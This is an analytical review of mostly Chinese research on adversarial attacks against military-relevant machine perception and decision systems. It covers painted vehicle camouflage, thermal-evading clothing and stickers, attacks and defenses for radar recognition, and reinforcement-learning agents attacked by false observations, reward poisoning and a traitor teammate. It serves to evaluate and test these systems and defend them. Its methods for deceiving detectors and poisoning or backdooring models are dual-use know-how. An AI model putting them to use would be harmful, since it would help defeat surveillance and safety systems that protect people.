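For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues photographed 1:12 models of an Audi at noon, in the afternoon, at night and in fog from a smoke machine. RAUCA performed almost the same as ACTIVE at noon (0.252 against 0.253) and clearly better at night (0.137 against 0.242). In fog, ACTIVE and DTA both did better than RAUCA, though the team reports that it had difficulty keeping the fog equally dense. Most patterns worked better on the models than in simulation, which the team attributes to camera positions that happened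 to suit the attack.

The same group later extended the method in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*. Zhou and colleagues found that the earlier renderer left many points of the pattern unoptimized, and corrected this. They also varied the camera positions more and gave the simulated car a surface closer to that of their physical scale models. The surface change makes the simulation better at predicting results on the scale models, but not necessarily on a painted vehicle.

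### More realistic simulation

Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, have also tried to make the simulated surface more realistic. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) use a renderer that accounts for the direction of the light and how different materials reflect it. A diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators, produces the pattern. The method also penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce and patterns that stand out from their surroundings. The second penalty matters because a pattern that deceives a detector but attracts human observers would have limited value as concealment. The team reports strong results in simulated and physical tests.

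Lou, Liang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University and the National University of Singapore argue in *R-PGA* (2026) that driving simulators are too crude for this work. Their method reconstructs an object from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs, and separates the surface's color from the light that falls on it. Without that separation, the program can "paint" a shadow or highlight that exists from only one angle, which no real pattern could reproduce.

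The other change is to the usual goal of a low average score, because a pattern can achieve a very low average and still fail completely from certain angles. R-PGA records the conditions in which the attack does badly and trains on them more often. In simulation, the method reduced average precision across six detectors from 0.613 to 0.068. The figure was 0.097 without the extra training and 0.126 without the separation of color and light, so the more realistic surface produced by that separation contributed more.

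R-PGA was much less effective against two larger detection models, DINO and GLIP. It cut the score of YOLOv3, the detector it was developed against, from 0.525 to 0.023. DINO's score fell only from 0.899 to 0.742, and GLIP's from 0.939 to 0.675. R-PGA still did better than every other method in the test. These patterns therefore transfer well among some common detectors, but an attacker can't assume they will work against an unknown and more capable one.

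On a 1:24 model car, R-PGA reduced YOLOv3's score from 0.913 to 0.284. Lou and colleagues claim a lead of 6.1 points over the extended version of RAUCA, which they name as the best rival and which reduced the score to 0.345. But in their own results ACTIVE reduced it to 0.328, so the lead over the best rival is 4.4 points.

### Aircraft seen from above

None of these vehicle studies tests an aircraft, and their results are a poor guide to how well a detector would find a painted aircraft in a satellite or drone image. The photographs and simulated views are rarely from more than about 20 meters away. DAS and R-PGA both include views from a camera pointing straight down at a car, which is the closest any of the studies comes to overhead imagery.

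Lou and colleagues cite separate research on aerial images: *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch against Aerial Detection* (2022), by Lian, Mei and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Wang, Mei and colleagues of attacks through the background. The background matters more in this setting because a parked aircraft stays in one place, so an attacker could also alter the ground nearby. The attacker also has fewer views to plan for, since a camera overhead sees mainly the aircraft's upper surfaces. But the aircraft may occupy only a few dozen pixels, too few to preserve a detailed pattern.

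### From a scale model to a fielded system

The physical tests of DAS, FCA, Adv-Camou, RAUCA and R-PGA all used toy cars or models. The Beihang and FCA teams both say they lacked the funds for more, and the Beihang group left tests on a real vehicle to future work. A model reproduces the shape of a car reasonably well, but not dirt, wear or the air between the camera and the target. R-PGA's photographs, taken 20 to 50 centimeters from a 1:24 model, correspond to distances of about 5 to 12 meters from a full-size car. A military camera might observe a vehicle from hundreds of times farther away, where a long lens can make the vehicle equally large in the picture but can't remove the haze.

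Results also vary between laboratories. In Zhou and colleagues' photographs, the DTA pattern cut YOLOv3's score from 0.770 to 0.339. In Lou and colleagues' photographs of a different model car, it cut the score only from 0.913 to 0.833. The car, the printing and the camera positions may all have contributed to the gap. Either result alone would be a misleading estimate of DTA's effect in the field, and a difference of a few points between two methods means little if results can vary this much between laboratories.

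The tests also used public detectors, trained on everyday photographs, to find ordinary cars. A military detector, by contrast, would probably be trained on images of military vehicles taken with its own type of sensor. An attacker without a copy of that detector would have to rely on transfer from another model, which worked badly against DINO and GLIP. If the system also had a thermal camera or radar, a pattern designed for visible light might have no effect on that sensor.

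A fielded system also has more than one chance to find its target. On the FCA toy car, Faster R-CNN was right in about a quarter of the photographs. If each look were independent, the chance of at least one correct detection in ten looks would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

In practice, successive looks are not independent, because a camera that misses the vehicle from one position will probably miss it again a moment later. But Lou and colleagues found that three camouflage methods tended to fail at similar angles, whatever the pattern, probably because of the car's shape and its uncovered parts. A drone that circles the vehicle has a good chance of reaching one of those angles, which supports the idea behind Tsinghua's moving camera. Moving the camera helps less if the system must identify the vehicle in several successive frames before it raises an alarm.

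The attack can still do harm despite these limits, because a missile or a fast drone may get only one brief view, and a short delay could be enough for the vehicle to escape. The published scores are best read as evidence that the weakness exists in physical objects, not as estimates of how often a painted vehicle would survive.

### Camouflage for testing and retraining

Zhou and colleagues propose using their camouflage to test detectors before deployment and to retrain them. Duan and colleagues suggest that their work can help strengthen recognition systems and could also protect privacy.

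The case for testing with painted camouflage is fairly strong, because detectors that found nearly every unpainted toy car missed most of the painted ones. Tests with clean images or bad weather would not have revealed this weakness. However, a test that uses a fixed pattern is easy to pass. RAUCA's pattern reduced YOLOv3's score to 0.304 in simulation, but YOLOX, which the team had not used to develop the pattern, still scored 0.611. This doesn't establish that YOLOX is more robust, because an opponent could develop a pattern against it. A fair test would use a new pattern developed for each detector, include random paint for comparison and confirm the ranking on physical objects.

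There is less evidence that retraining detectors on camouflage makes them more robust. The experiments measure how well the camouflage works against existing detectors, not how much a detector improves after training on it, and the Beihang group explicitly left that question for later. A detector might learn to recognize one pattern as a car and remain just as vulnerable to others. To show a real improvement, researchers would have to test the retrained detector on patterns from other methods and on a new pattern designed to fool it, and report whether it had become worse at finding ordinary vehicles.

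This work may have an offensive purpose as well as a defensive one, since a pattern that exposes a fault in a detector can also be used to exploit it. Military interest in the subject extends beyond China; South Korea's defense agency, for example, has funded comparable work. Adv-Camou and FCA show that researchers at PLA institutions have developed such patterns and tested them on models. Neither paper describes a military vehicle, a military detector or a plan to use the patterns in the field.

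## Infrared and radar target recognition under attack

The painted patterns in the camouflage studies change the light that reaches an ordinary camera. A thermal infrared camera records the heat an object gives off, and a radar records the echo of its own signal. A new color of paint may leave both unchanged, so an attacker has to alter the object's heat or its echo. Chinese researchers have altered the heat given off by real people and cars, but their published radar attacks have mostly altered recorded data.

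The physics of heat radiation gives the attacker two options. The power that a surface radiates per unit area is

M = eσT⁴

Here T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and e is the emissivity, which measures how readily the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1. A surface at 34 °C radiates about 14% more than the same surface at 24 °C. An attacker can therefore alter a thermal image by changing the temperature of parts of an object or covering them with a material of different emissivity. Both methods are harder than printing a pattern on paper, and the thermal image has only one gray channel and much less texture than a color photograph.

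### Hiding people from thermal cameras

A group at Tsinghua led by Zhu Xiaopei has worked on this problem for more than five years. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, had people hold a heated board in front of them, and believed this to be the first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector. The board worked only from the front. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, replaced it with a garment that partly blocks body heat, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, designed a new garment on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. The first two studies report the fall in the detector's average precision, and the third reports the share of people it missed:

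| Test | Camera and distance | Detector | With the attack | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, 2021 | HTI-301, 3–15 m | YOLOv3 | Precision down 34.5% | Blank board: down 14.9% |
| Clothing, 2022 | FLIR T630sc, 3, 5 and 7 m | YOLOv3 | Precision down 64.6% | Random pattern: down 28.3%; full insulation: 22.8%; ordinary clothes: 4.0% |
| Clothing, 2026 | FLIR T630sc, 3, 5 and 7 m | YOLOv9 | Missed 80.1% indoors, 76.9% outdoors | Random pattern: 26.5% and 23.0%; ordinary clothes: 7.1% and 8.4% |

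The controls are better than those in most of the camouflage studies. In the 2026 tests, the optimized pattern hid people about 54 percentage points more often than a random one, both indoors and outdoors, so most of the effect came from the optimization. More surprisingly, in the 2022 controls, clothing that blocked heat everywhere impaired detection slightly less than clothing that blocked it in a random pattern, and far less than the optimized design. Hiding a person's heat and deceiving a model are evidently different tasks, probably because a uniformly dark torso still has the outline of a person.

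The 2026 success rates depend on the detector's confidence threshold, which the defender controls. The team counted a person as found only if the detector's confidence reached 0.7. In simulation, lowering the threshold reduced the attack's success, although the optimized pattern remained much more effective than the random one at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A defender could therefore weaken the attack somewhat by accepting more false alarms. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that above about 30 °C, the insulated areas grow nearly as warm as the wearer's body, so the pattern fades from the image.

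Distance is a more serious limit for military use. In the 2022 tests, when the wearer faced the camera, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time between 3 and 7 meters, and its success rate fell faster beyond that. The street photographs used to train these detectors came from a camera with 512 pixels across a vertical view of 37 degrees. In such a camera, a person 1.75 meters tall is about 190 pixels high at 7 meters but less than 3 pixels high at 500 meters. A longer lens would make the person larger in the image. But infrared small-target detectors look for distant objects only a few pixels across, which are too small to show a pattern, so results for pedestrians don't carry over to them.

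The attacks transferred only moderately to other detectors. In simulation, the 2022 pattern designed against YOLOv3 lowered the precision of three other detectors by 14% to 33%. A pattern designed against four detectors at once lowered precision by 25% to 67% in simulation and by 16% to 52% on a real garment. Deformable DETR, which uses the newer transformer design, had the smallest drop each time. That fits the results for painted cars, where DINO and GLIP also resisted patterns designed for older detectors.

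Zhu and colleagues also tried five defenses against the 2022 pattern, but only on digital images. The best one raised the detector's precision from 12.3% to 36.8%, which would still leave it of little use.

Other studies report physical success rates that look higher. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), from the Karamay campus of China University of Petroleum, tested one pattern on five infrared datasets and nine detectors and reports a physical success rate of 92.59%. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) used a black-box attack to compare simple shapes at several distances and found average success rates of 61.1% for lines, 61.2% for triangles and 96.2% for ellipses. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from Wuhan University and partners in Japan and Switzerland, also examined how the size, shape and position of warm and cool areas affect a detector. The success rates come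 from different cameras, distances and detectors, so they don't establish that one method is better than another. As with painted cars, a rate is also hard to interpret without a random pattern for comparison.

The Tsinghua papers present the work as research on driving, security cameras and temperature screening. The 2021 and 2022 papers acknowledge grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, one of which is a U-type joint grant, as with ARES. The 2022 paper also acknowledges a joint fund with Toyota.

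### Cars with warm engines

The camouflage teams tested their patterns on toy cars and scale models. A toy would be a particularly poor substitute in infrared, because a real car has a hot engine and uneven temperatures across its body. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on two real Mercedes-Benz cars. The researchers developed the stickers on a simulated car made from thermal photographs of a real one with its engine running, and aimed to hide the car when viewed from any side or from above.

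In physical tests at various distances and viewing angles, the detector Faster R-CNN missed the altered car 91.49% of the time, compared with 6.21% for a car with randomly shaped stickers and 0.66% for an unaltered car. This is stronger evidence than any of the toy-car results, because the object was full size and the random stickers had so little effect. However, the attack was white-box, and both cars were the same model.

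The team also reports success rates of 73% to 96% against six detectors it had not used to develop the stickers. These results come from simulation, where detection was less reliable even without the designed stickers. YOLOv3, for example, missed the simulated car 25% of the time with no stickers, 50% with random ones and 87% with the designed ones. The designed stickers beat random ones by 37 to 70 percentage points across the six detectors.

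### One patch for two cameras

Many systems pair an ordinary camera with a thermal one, so a pattern that fools only one of them fails. Wei Xingxing's group at Beihang has tried to fool both with a single patch whose shape shows up in visible light and in infrared. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 73.33% and 69.17%. A companion paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), reports more than 80% against several detectors. The group also tested the patches on real people, varying the posture, scene, angle and distance.

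To judge a combined system, a tester needs to know how often both detectors miss at once. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time against each detector could defeat both at once between 40% and 70% of the time.

There is some evidence that the Beihang patch works only under favorable conditions. When Zhu and colleagues tested its infrared effect from all directions in the Tsinghua car simulation, Faster R-CNN missed the car 20% of the time, barely more than the 18% for random shapes. The test put the patch at a disadvantage because its designers had optimized it for individual images and a narrow range of angles, but a moving sensor would not stay within that range. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) also describes robustness as an unsolved problem for earlier attacks on paired cameras and proposes a new patch to address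 it.

### What a radar recognizes

Radar finds the distance to an object from the time its echo takes to return. Using a wider band of frequencies lets it separate points that are closer together:

smallest separation = c / 2B

Here c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz, the radar can separate points 15 centimeters apart along its line of sight. It can then produce a high-resolution range profile, a row of numbers giving the echo strength in each slice of distance. An aircraft's nose, engines and tail may each produce a peak. The profile changes as the aircraft turns, so a model has to recognize many profiles of the same aircraft.

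Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces a two-dimensional image by combining echoes from many positions as the radar moves along a path, usually on an aircraft or satellite. The image may look like a grainy photograph, but each bright point, called a scattering center, marks a part of the target that reflected the signal strongly.

Two reviews from NUDT cover attacks on models that recognize such data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain that the military is interested because satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can read in time, so recognition models will increasingly run on the aircraft or satellite itself. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), focuses on radar and opens with an example in which a slight change to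 a SAR image makes a model confidently identify a self-propelled howitzer as a bulldozer.

The reviews classify attacks by aim, attacker's knowledge and timing. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. All the infrared attacks described so far are of this type. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. One form plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on images that contain a particular trigger. Gao and colleagues knew of no published backdoor study for radar recognition in 2023, but they list backdoors as an open problem. Radar images of foreign equipment are scarce, so developers often start from a model that someone else trained, which could already contain a backdoor.

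### Attacks on stored radar images

The 2023 review lists 18 studies of evasion attacks, 14 on two-dimensional images and four on range profiles. These studies use very little data. Thirteen of the 14 image studies use MSTAR, a public American collection of SAR images of military vehicles. Three of the four range-profile studies use profiles of the same three aircraft types, and the fourth uses profiles derived from MSTAR.

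Eleven of the 18 studies also assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which Gao and colleagues consider unrealistic in a real confrontation. Black-box attacks take longer to compute and usually succeed less often, though an attack in one of the reviewed studies fooled SAR models more than 60% of the time without access to the models' training images.

Sun and colleagues give an example of how to evaluate a model. They used 420 SAR images of container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers, and tested a network on a fifth of them under six attacks. Similarity compares the structure of the altered image with that of the original, and a score of 1 would mean no difference:

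| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy under attack | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | 62.8% | 0.08 |
| PGD | White-box | 29.1% | 0.23 |
| DeepFool | White-box | 29.1% | 0.90 |
| C&W | White-box | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| HSJA | Black-box | 62.8% | 0.68 |
| One pixel | Black-box | 79.8% | 0.90 |

PGD and DeepFool reduced accuracy to the same level, but an analyst who checked the images would be much more likely to notice PGD's changes. However, the test is so small that one image changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. The results also omit accuracy on unaltered images, so readers can't tell how much of the error each attack caused.

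The 2021 review recommends testing with both targeted and untargeted attacks, including transferred ones. It also recommends testing both single-step attacks and the stronger multi-step ones, because a military opponent may get only one chance.

Radar models may be fragile partly because they learn the wrong part of the image. One study in the 2023 review found that ordinary SAR models rely heavily on the ground around a vehicle, while models with adversarial training rely mainly on the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that SAR models depend too much on the background. Its attack warps the image slightly instead of adding noise, with separate limits for the target and its surroundings. The paper reports that the attack greatly reduces the performance of leading models and is harder to see than earlier attacks. A test that limits only the change in each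 pixel could miss this weakness to warping, because moving a bright point by one pixel may greatly change two pixel values while leaving the picture almost the same.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attack on two sensors together. They trained one model on optical images of five kinds of land, such as forest and residential areas, and another on SAR images of the same places. The attack changed one pixel out of 1,024, at the same position in both images but by different amounts. Accuracy fell from 92.36% to 30.98% for the optical model and from 81.24% to 42.07% for the radar model. In the review's example, one model mistook a residential area for forest and the other mistook it for water. A system that compared the two answers would have detected the conflict, so to fool it, the attacker would have had to make both models give the same wrong answer.

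### From a stored image to a real echo

All of these radar tests altered data that a computer already held. Producing the same change on a real target is much harder, because each pixel combines many reflected waves that may strengthen or cancel one another. In the scattering model that Gao and colleagues describe, the phase of a reflection (its position in the wave's cycle) depends on where the reflecting point is and on the viewing angle φ:

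phase = −(4πf / c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)

At 10 gigahertz, a radar's wavelength is 3 centimeters, so moving a reflecting point on a vehicle 7.5 millimeters toward the radar shifts the phase by half a cycle, and a reflection that strengthened another may now cancel it. Turning the vehicle slightly can have the same effect. An adversarial change designed for one radar image may therefore disappear in the next.

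Research up to 2023 moved toward physical attacks in stages. Early studies treated radar images like grayscale photographs and altered any pixel. Later studies kept the changes on or near the target, since the background changes as a vehicle moves. The most recent studies in the review require each change to look like a reflection from a real structure. Three of the image studies do this, but only for a stationary target in a single image. One range-profile study considers how a jammer might add the false signal, but not how the target's orientation would affect the result.

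Gao and colleagues report that none of the 18 attacks had a reliable physical form. By contrast, all ten of the infrared and visible-infrared studies described above include physical tests. They differ because a researcher can photograph a volunteer with a thermal camera in a corridor, but a radar test needs a suitable radar, a target and precise control of the echo. Gao and colleagues list physical realization as one of their five open problems and add that a useful attack would have to work on radars of different resolutions. Chinese military writers' own ideas for altering a target's signature are proposals rather than measured results.

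### A lightweight defense for range profiles

Gao and colleagues also reported in 2023 that nobody had proposed a defense for models that recognize range profiles. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) have since tested such a defense in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*. Shen and Chen work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, part of the state space group CASC. Zhong works at the National Key Laboratory of Automatic Target Recognition at NUDT in Changsha. The study has both arms-industry and military affiliations, and it deals directly with air targets.

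The team used 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target. It attacked a small neural network with FGSM, with PGD and with examples transferred from another model. The defense has three layers:

1. Fast adversarial training makes the network itself more resistant.
2. A second network tries to remove the attacker's changes from each input.
3. An anomaly detector checks for suspicious cases after recognition.

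With all three layers, the attack success rate was 9.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the model took less than 20% longer to produce an answer. Keeping the delay short matters because a radar has to identify an aircraft in time for a response. Shen and colleagues see the method as a practical way to protect radar recognition against interference.

It is less clear how much the defense recovered, because the abstract doesn't give the attack success rate or the loss of accuracy for the undefended network. A fall to 9.2% would be a large improvement from 90% but a modest one from 20%. It also matters which attack produced the figure, since fast adversarial training usually relies on one-step attacks, and in Dong's tests on photographs, a network trained that way kept almost no accuracy against PGD. The cleaning network and the anomaly detector may make up for this, but the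 three attacks are standard ones, and an adaptive attacker would try to get past those two layers as well.

When the anomaly detector rejects an altered profile, the attacker has failed to pass one aircraft off as another, but the radar still hasn't identified the aircraft. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid identification. Existing detectors also can't distinguish an attack from a type of target that was missing from the training data, which Gao and colleagues describe as an open problem. The distinction matters because an attack calls for suspicion, while a new type of target calls for adding a class to the model, and a military radar is likely to encounter both.

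## Testing learning agents for air combat and command decisions

Shen and colleagues' defense protects the step at which a radar identifies an aircraft. The next step is to decide what to do about it, and Chinese researchers are developing programs that make such decisions in simulated dogfights and battles. Most use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. Its policy, usually a neural network, chooses an action for each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total of all rewards from now on:

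return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Unlike a classifier's mistake, which affects one image, an agent's mistake also changes the situation it faces at its next decision.

### Four ways to attack an agent

The most direct attack falsifies the agent's observations, such as the distance to a missile. It closely resembles an attack on an image classifier, and testers often use the same algorithms. An attacker can instead train an opponent to find moves that the agent handles badly. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* that such an opponent influences the agent's observations indirectly, because its own behavior is part of what the agent observes.

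If several agents work as a team, an attacker may take control of one and use it to mislead the others. An attacker with access to training can also poison it by altering the rewards, so that the agent learns to pursue the wrong goal.

### A missile at 9.8 kilometers

Suppose an agent evades when the measured distance to a missile is under 10 km. The missile is 9.8 km away, but an attacker can change the measurement by up to 3%. Increasing it by 3% gives about 10.1 km, so the agent does not evade.

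A random error would be much less dangerous than the attacker's, which makes the agent choose wrongly every time. Only an error above about 2% moves the reading past 10 km, so if random errors are spread evenly between −3% and +3%, the agent chooses wrongly about 16% of the time.

The effect of a wrong decision on the whole engagement depends on what happens next. Suppose the missile closes at 1 km per second and the agent makes one decision each second. At the next decision the missile is 8.8 km away, the false reading is 9.1 km, and the agent evades. If it could still have escaped at 9.8 km but not at 8.8 km, that one wrong decision loses the aircraft. An agent that made no other mistake in 100 decisions would have been right 99% of the time and still lost. Another agent might make 20 wrong decisions while no missile was near, waste some fuel and win. Ranking the two by their share of wrong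 decisions would put the losing agent first.

Testers therefore need to measure the return over the whole engagement. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error*, use a model in which an adversary v replaces the true state s with a false one, v(s). The false state must stay within B(s), a small set of states around the true one. The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any permitted adversary can cause:

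min over v of E [ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(v(sₜ))) ]

The policy π chooses an action based on the false state, but the reward R and the next state depend on the true state. The missile continues its approach from 9.8 km even if the agent's instruments show a different distance.

The minimum covers whole sequences of errors, so the adversary may choose a sequence that does no immediate harm but leads the agent into a bad position later. Testers usually can't calculate the minimum exactly, so they train an attacker and report the lowest return to which it reduces the agent. Like measured robust accuracy, this figure is an upper limit on the true value.

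### Simulated dogfights

Kong and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, simulated a close-range gun fight between two drones. Each drone is a single moving point, and the agent controls its acceleration along and across the flight path and its roll angle. The agent observes 14 numbers giving the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. It wins if it stays behind the target and keeps its nose pointed within 30 degrees of it for five decision periods in a row.

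To make the agent more robust, the team added a training penalty related to an upper bound on how much false observations can reduce its performance. They report that simulations confirmed the resulting strategy's performance and robustness. Their model allows for errors chosen by an opponent, but the errors they used were random within the bounds. The result is therefore evidence of robustness to sensor noise but doesn't establish adversarial robustness. An opponent might be able to prevent the agent from winning by spoiling its aim only once in every five periods.

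The same group's *Air combat autonomous maneuver decision for one-on-one within visual range engagement* (2020) uses a method for training several agents at once. An opponent that changes its behavior makes the environment unstable, and an agent that learns alone may never settle on a good policy.

Contests provide a wider range of opponents. *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for a national Chinese contest in which teams of aircraft fight each other. The researchers come from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian university and the Huaru Research Institute. They used expert rules to produce an initial policy and training data, then trained the agent against many opponents, which they varied as it improved. It won more than 70% of its games against 12 of the contest's top 16 teams, which used varied styles and recent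 methods. However, none of those teams had built their agents to find this agent's weaknesses.

*BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source simulator for air combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles. It includes models of the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. Tan works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The simulator trains agents against scripted opponents, and the paper's experiments with teams of agents check that standard training methods run on it. Scripted opponents can't adapt to an agent's weaknesses, but a tester could replace them with ones that learn.

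Weapons guided from the ground can also be attacked through their command link. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Guidance Strategy Against Cyber-Attacks*, Shang and Cai train a missile guidance policy using a model that includes attacks on guidance commands. They argue that most existing guidance strategies ignore such attacks and perform much worse once one begins.

### Training an opponent to win

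*FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, shows that testing agents against ordinary opponents can be misleading. The researchers froze a trained agent, trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving, and recorded how often the opponent won. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across three training methods, the new opponents won between 90% and 96% of the time, depending on the method and on which side of the screen the agent played. Even agents trained with League, a method that trains an agent against a collection of other agents, lost 94% of the time. Training against two-player opponents helped somewhat, since agents trained only in single-player games were easier to exploit than almost all of the others.

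An agent that wins 70% of its matches in a contest may therefore win very few against an opponent that has had time to study it. The Chinese air-combat agents might do better than the fighting-game agents, but only testing them against such an opponent would show this.

Testing an agent against a single trained attacker isn't enough to measure its robustness. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, made with three methods and many settings. The best settings for attacking one defense often failed against another, so a tester who reuses an attacker from an earlier study may overestimate a new agent's robustness.

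As with classifiers, a good average can hide a poor result against the attack an opponent would choose, so the paper uses conditional value at risk, which averages only a chosen fraction of the results, starting from the worst. Suppose agent A has a return of 100 against each of nine attackers and 0 against a tenth, while agent B has a return of 80 against all ten. A has the higher average, 90 to 80, but over the worst tenth of results, A scores 0 and B scores 80.

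### MARLSafe's test of cooperating agents

With groups of drones, another problem is how agents behave when a teammate fails. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes itself as the first robustness analysis of cooperating learning agents. It used the strategy game StarCraft II, which is still a common test.

Beihang researchers built MARLSafe, which tests a team of learning agents against three kinds of attack. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names drone control, traffic management and power management among the applications that need such tests. One author works at the 38th institute of CETC, a state electronics group in the arms industry. The experiments used only the video game StarCraft.

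In the first battle, called 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an identical team. In the second, 11m, there are 11 Marines on each side. The game's built-in program controls the enemy at its hardest setting. The team trained its agents with two popular methods, QMIX and MAPPO, and attacked them as follows:

- For the observation test, it used FGSM with a budget of 0.05 to make each agent less likely to choose its best action. This is a white-box attack.
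- For the reward test, it reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training game. The attacker needs access to training but no knowledge of the model.
- For the traitor test, it took control of one agent and trained it to make the team lose, while the other agents' policies stayed fixed. The traitor couldn't see the whole battlefield or its teammates' observations.

The table shows the share of games the agents won, with 32 games for each result:

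| Battle | Training method | No attack | False observations | Altered rewards | Traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

False observations reduced QMIX's win rate to below 15%. Guo and colleagues write that this happened to both methods, but their results don't show it for MAPPO, which kept about two-thirds of its wins in one battle and a third in the other. The agents' networks have the same structure under both methods, so the team suggests that the difference comes from the central network each method uses during training. MAPPO might still do much worse against a stronger attack, since FGSM takes only one step and considers only the current decision.

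The attacker reversed the largest rewards, which were for damaging or killing enemies, and the agents learned to avoid fighting. The 11 Marines trained with QMIX lost about two Marines per game and killed no enemies.

The traitor usually hid behind its teammates while they fought, but its behavior also disrupted their decisions. A team with a traitor has one fewer fighter, which could explain some of its losses. MARLSafe partly addresses this for the Marines by noting that 10 Marines beat 11 almost every time in the standard version of that battle. It gives no such comparison for 2s3z, where the traitor was one of only two Stalkers. QMIX's 6.3% win rate against the traitor represents only two wins in 32 games, too few to support the paper's suggestion that QMIX is more robust to this attack. MARLSafe includes no defense.

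Li Simin, MARLSafe's corresponding author, and his colleagues later developed a stronger traitor. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), the attacker learns which action by each teammate would do the most harm and tries to push the teammate toward it. The attack outperformed rival attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them in StarCraft and half in robot control. In a battle of 10 Marines against 11, the victims arrived late and spread their fire over too many enemies. The paper also reports real-world results. Li's more recent *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also examines resilience.

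### Misleading one agent at a time

Using a traitor requires controlling an agent throughout the battle. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic and present an attack that only changes observations. At each moment, the attack selects one agent and the action by that agent that would hurt the team most, then alters the agent's observation to produce that action. The attacker can't see inside the real agents, so it trains substitutes to imitate them and runs the C&W attack on those.

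The team tested the attack on ordinary agents trained with QMIX and on agents trained with ROMANCE, a defense that exposes them to many attackers during training. The table gives their win rates when the attack runs at every step:

| Game | Ordinary: normal | Ordinary: attacked | ROMANCE: normal | ROMANCE: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 100% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 100% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
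| StarCraft, bane vs. bane | 100% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| StarCraft, 27 Marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 84% | 29% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| Football, 3 vs. 1 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

ROMANCE lowered the agents' performance in normal play by an average of almost 8 percentage points and raised it under attack by at most 2 points. That is a poor tradeoff against this attacker, although the defense may work better against attacks more like those in its training. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies another approach, an in-flight filter for policies that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Such a filter can supplement or replace robust training.

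Chen and colleagues also compared their attack with a version of MARLSafe's observation test, which affects every agent at once. This version did more damage in the two largest battles, but it made bigger changes, and a detector of abnormal behavior caught them more reliably. According to the paper, the changes were random, whereas Guo and colleagues used FGSM, so the comparison may understate the damage MARLSafe's own attack would do.

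The attack needs less access than a traitor does, but it is harder than the paper's term "strict black-box" suggests. While preparing the attack, the attacker can override the victims' actions and observe the results. The selection step also uses the state of the whole game. To use this attack, an army would need a working copy of the enemy's system to practice on and a very good view of the battlefield during the attack.

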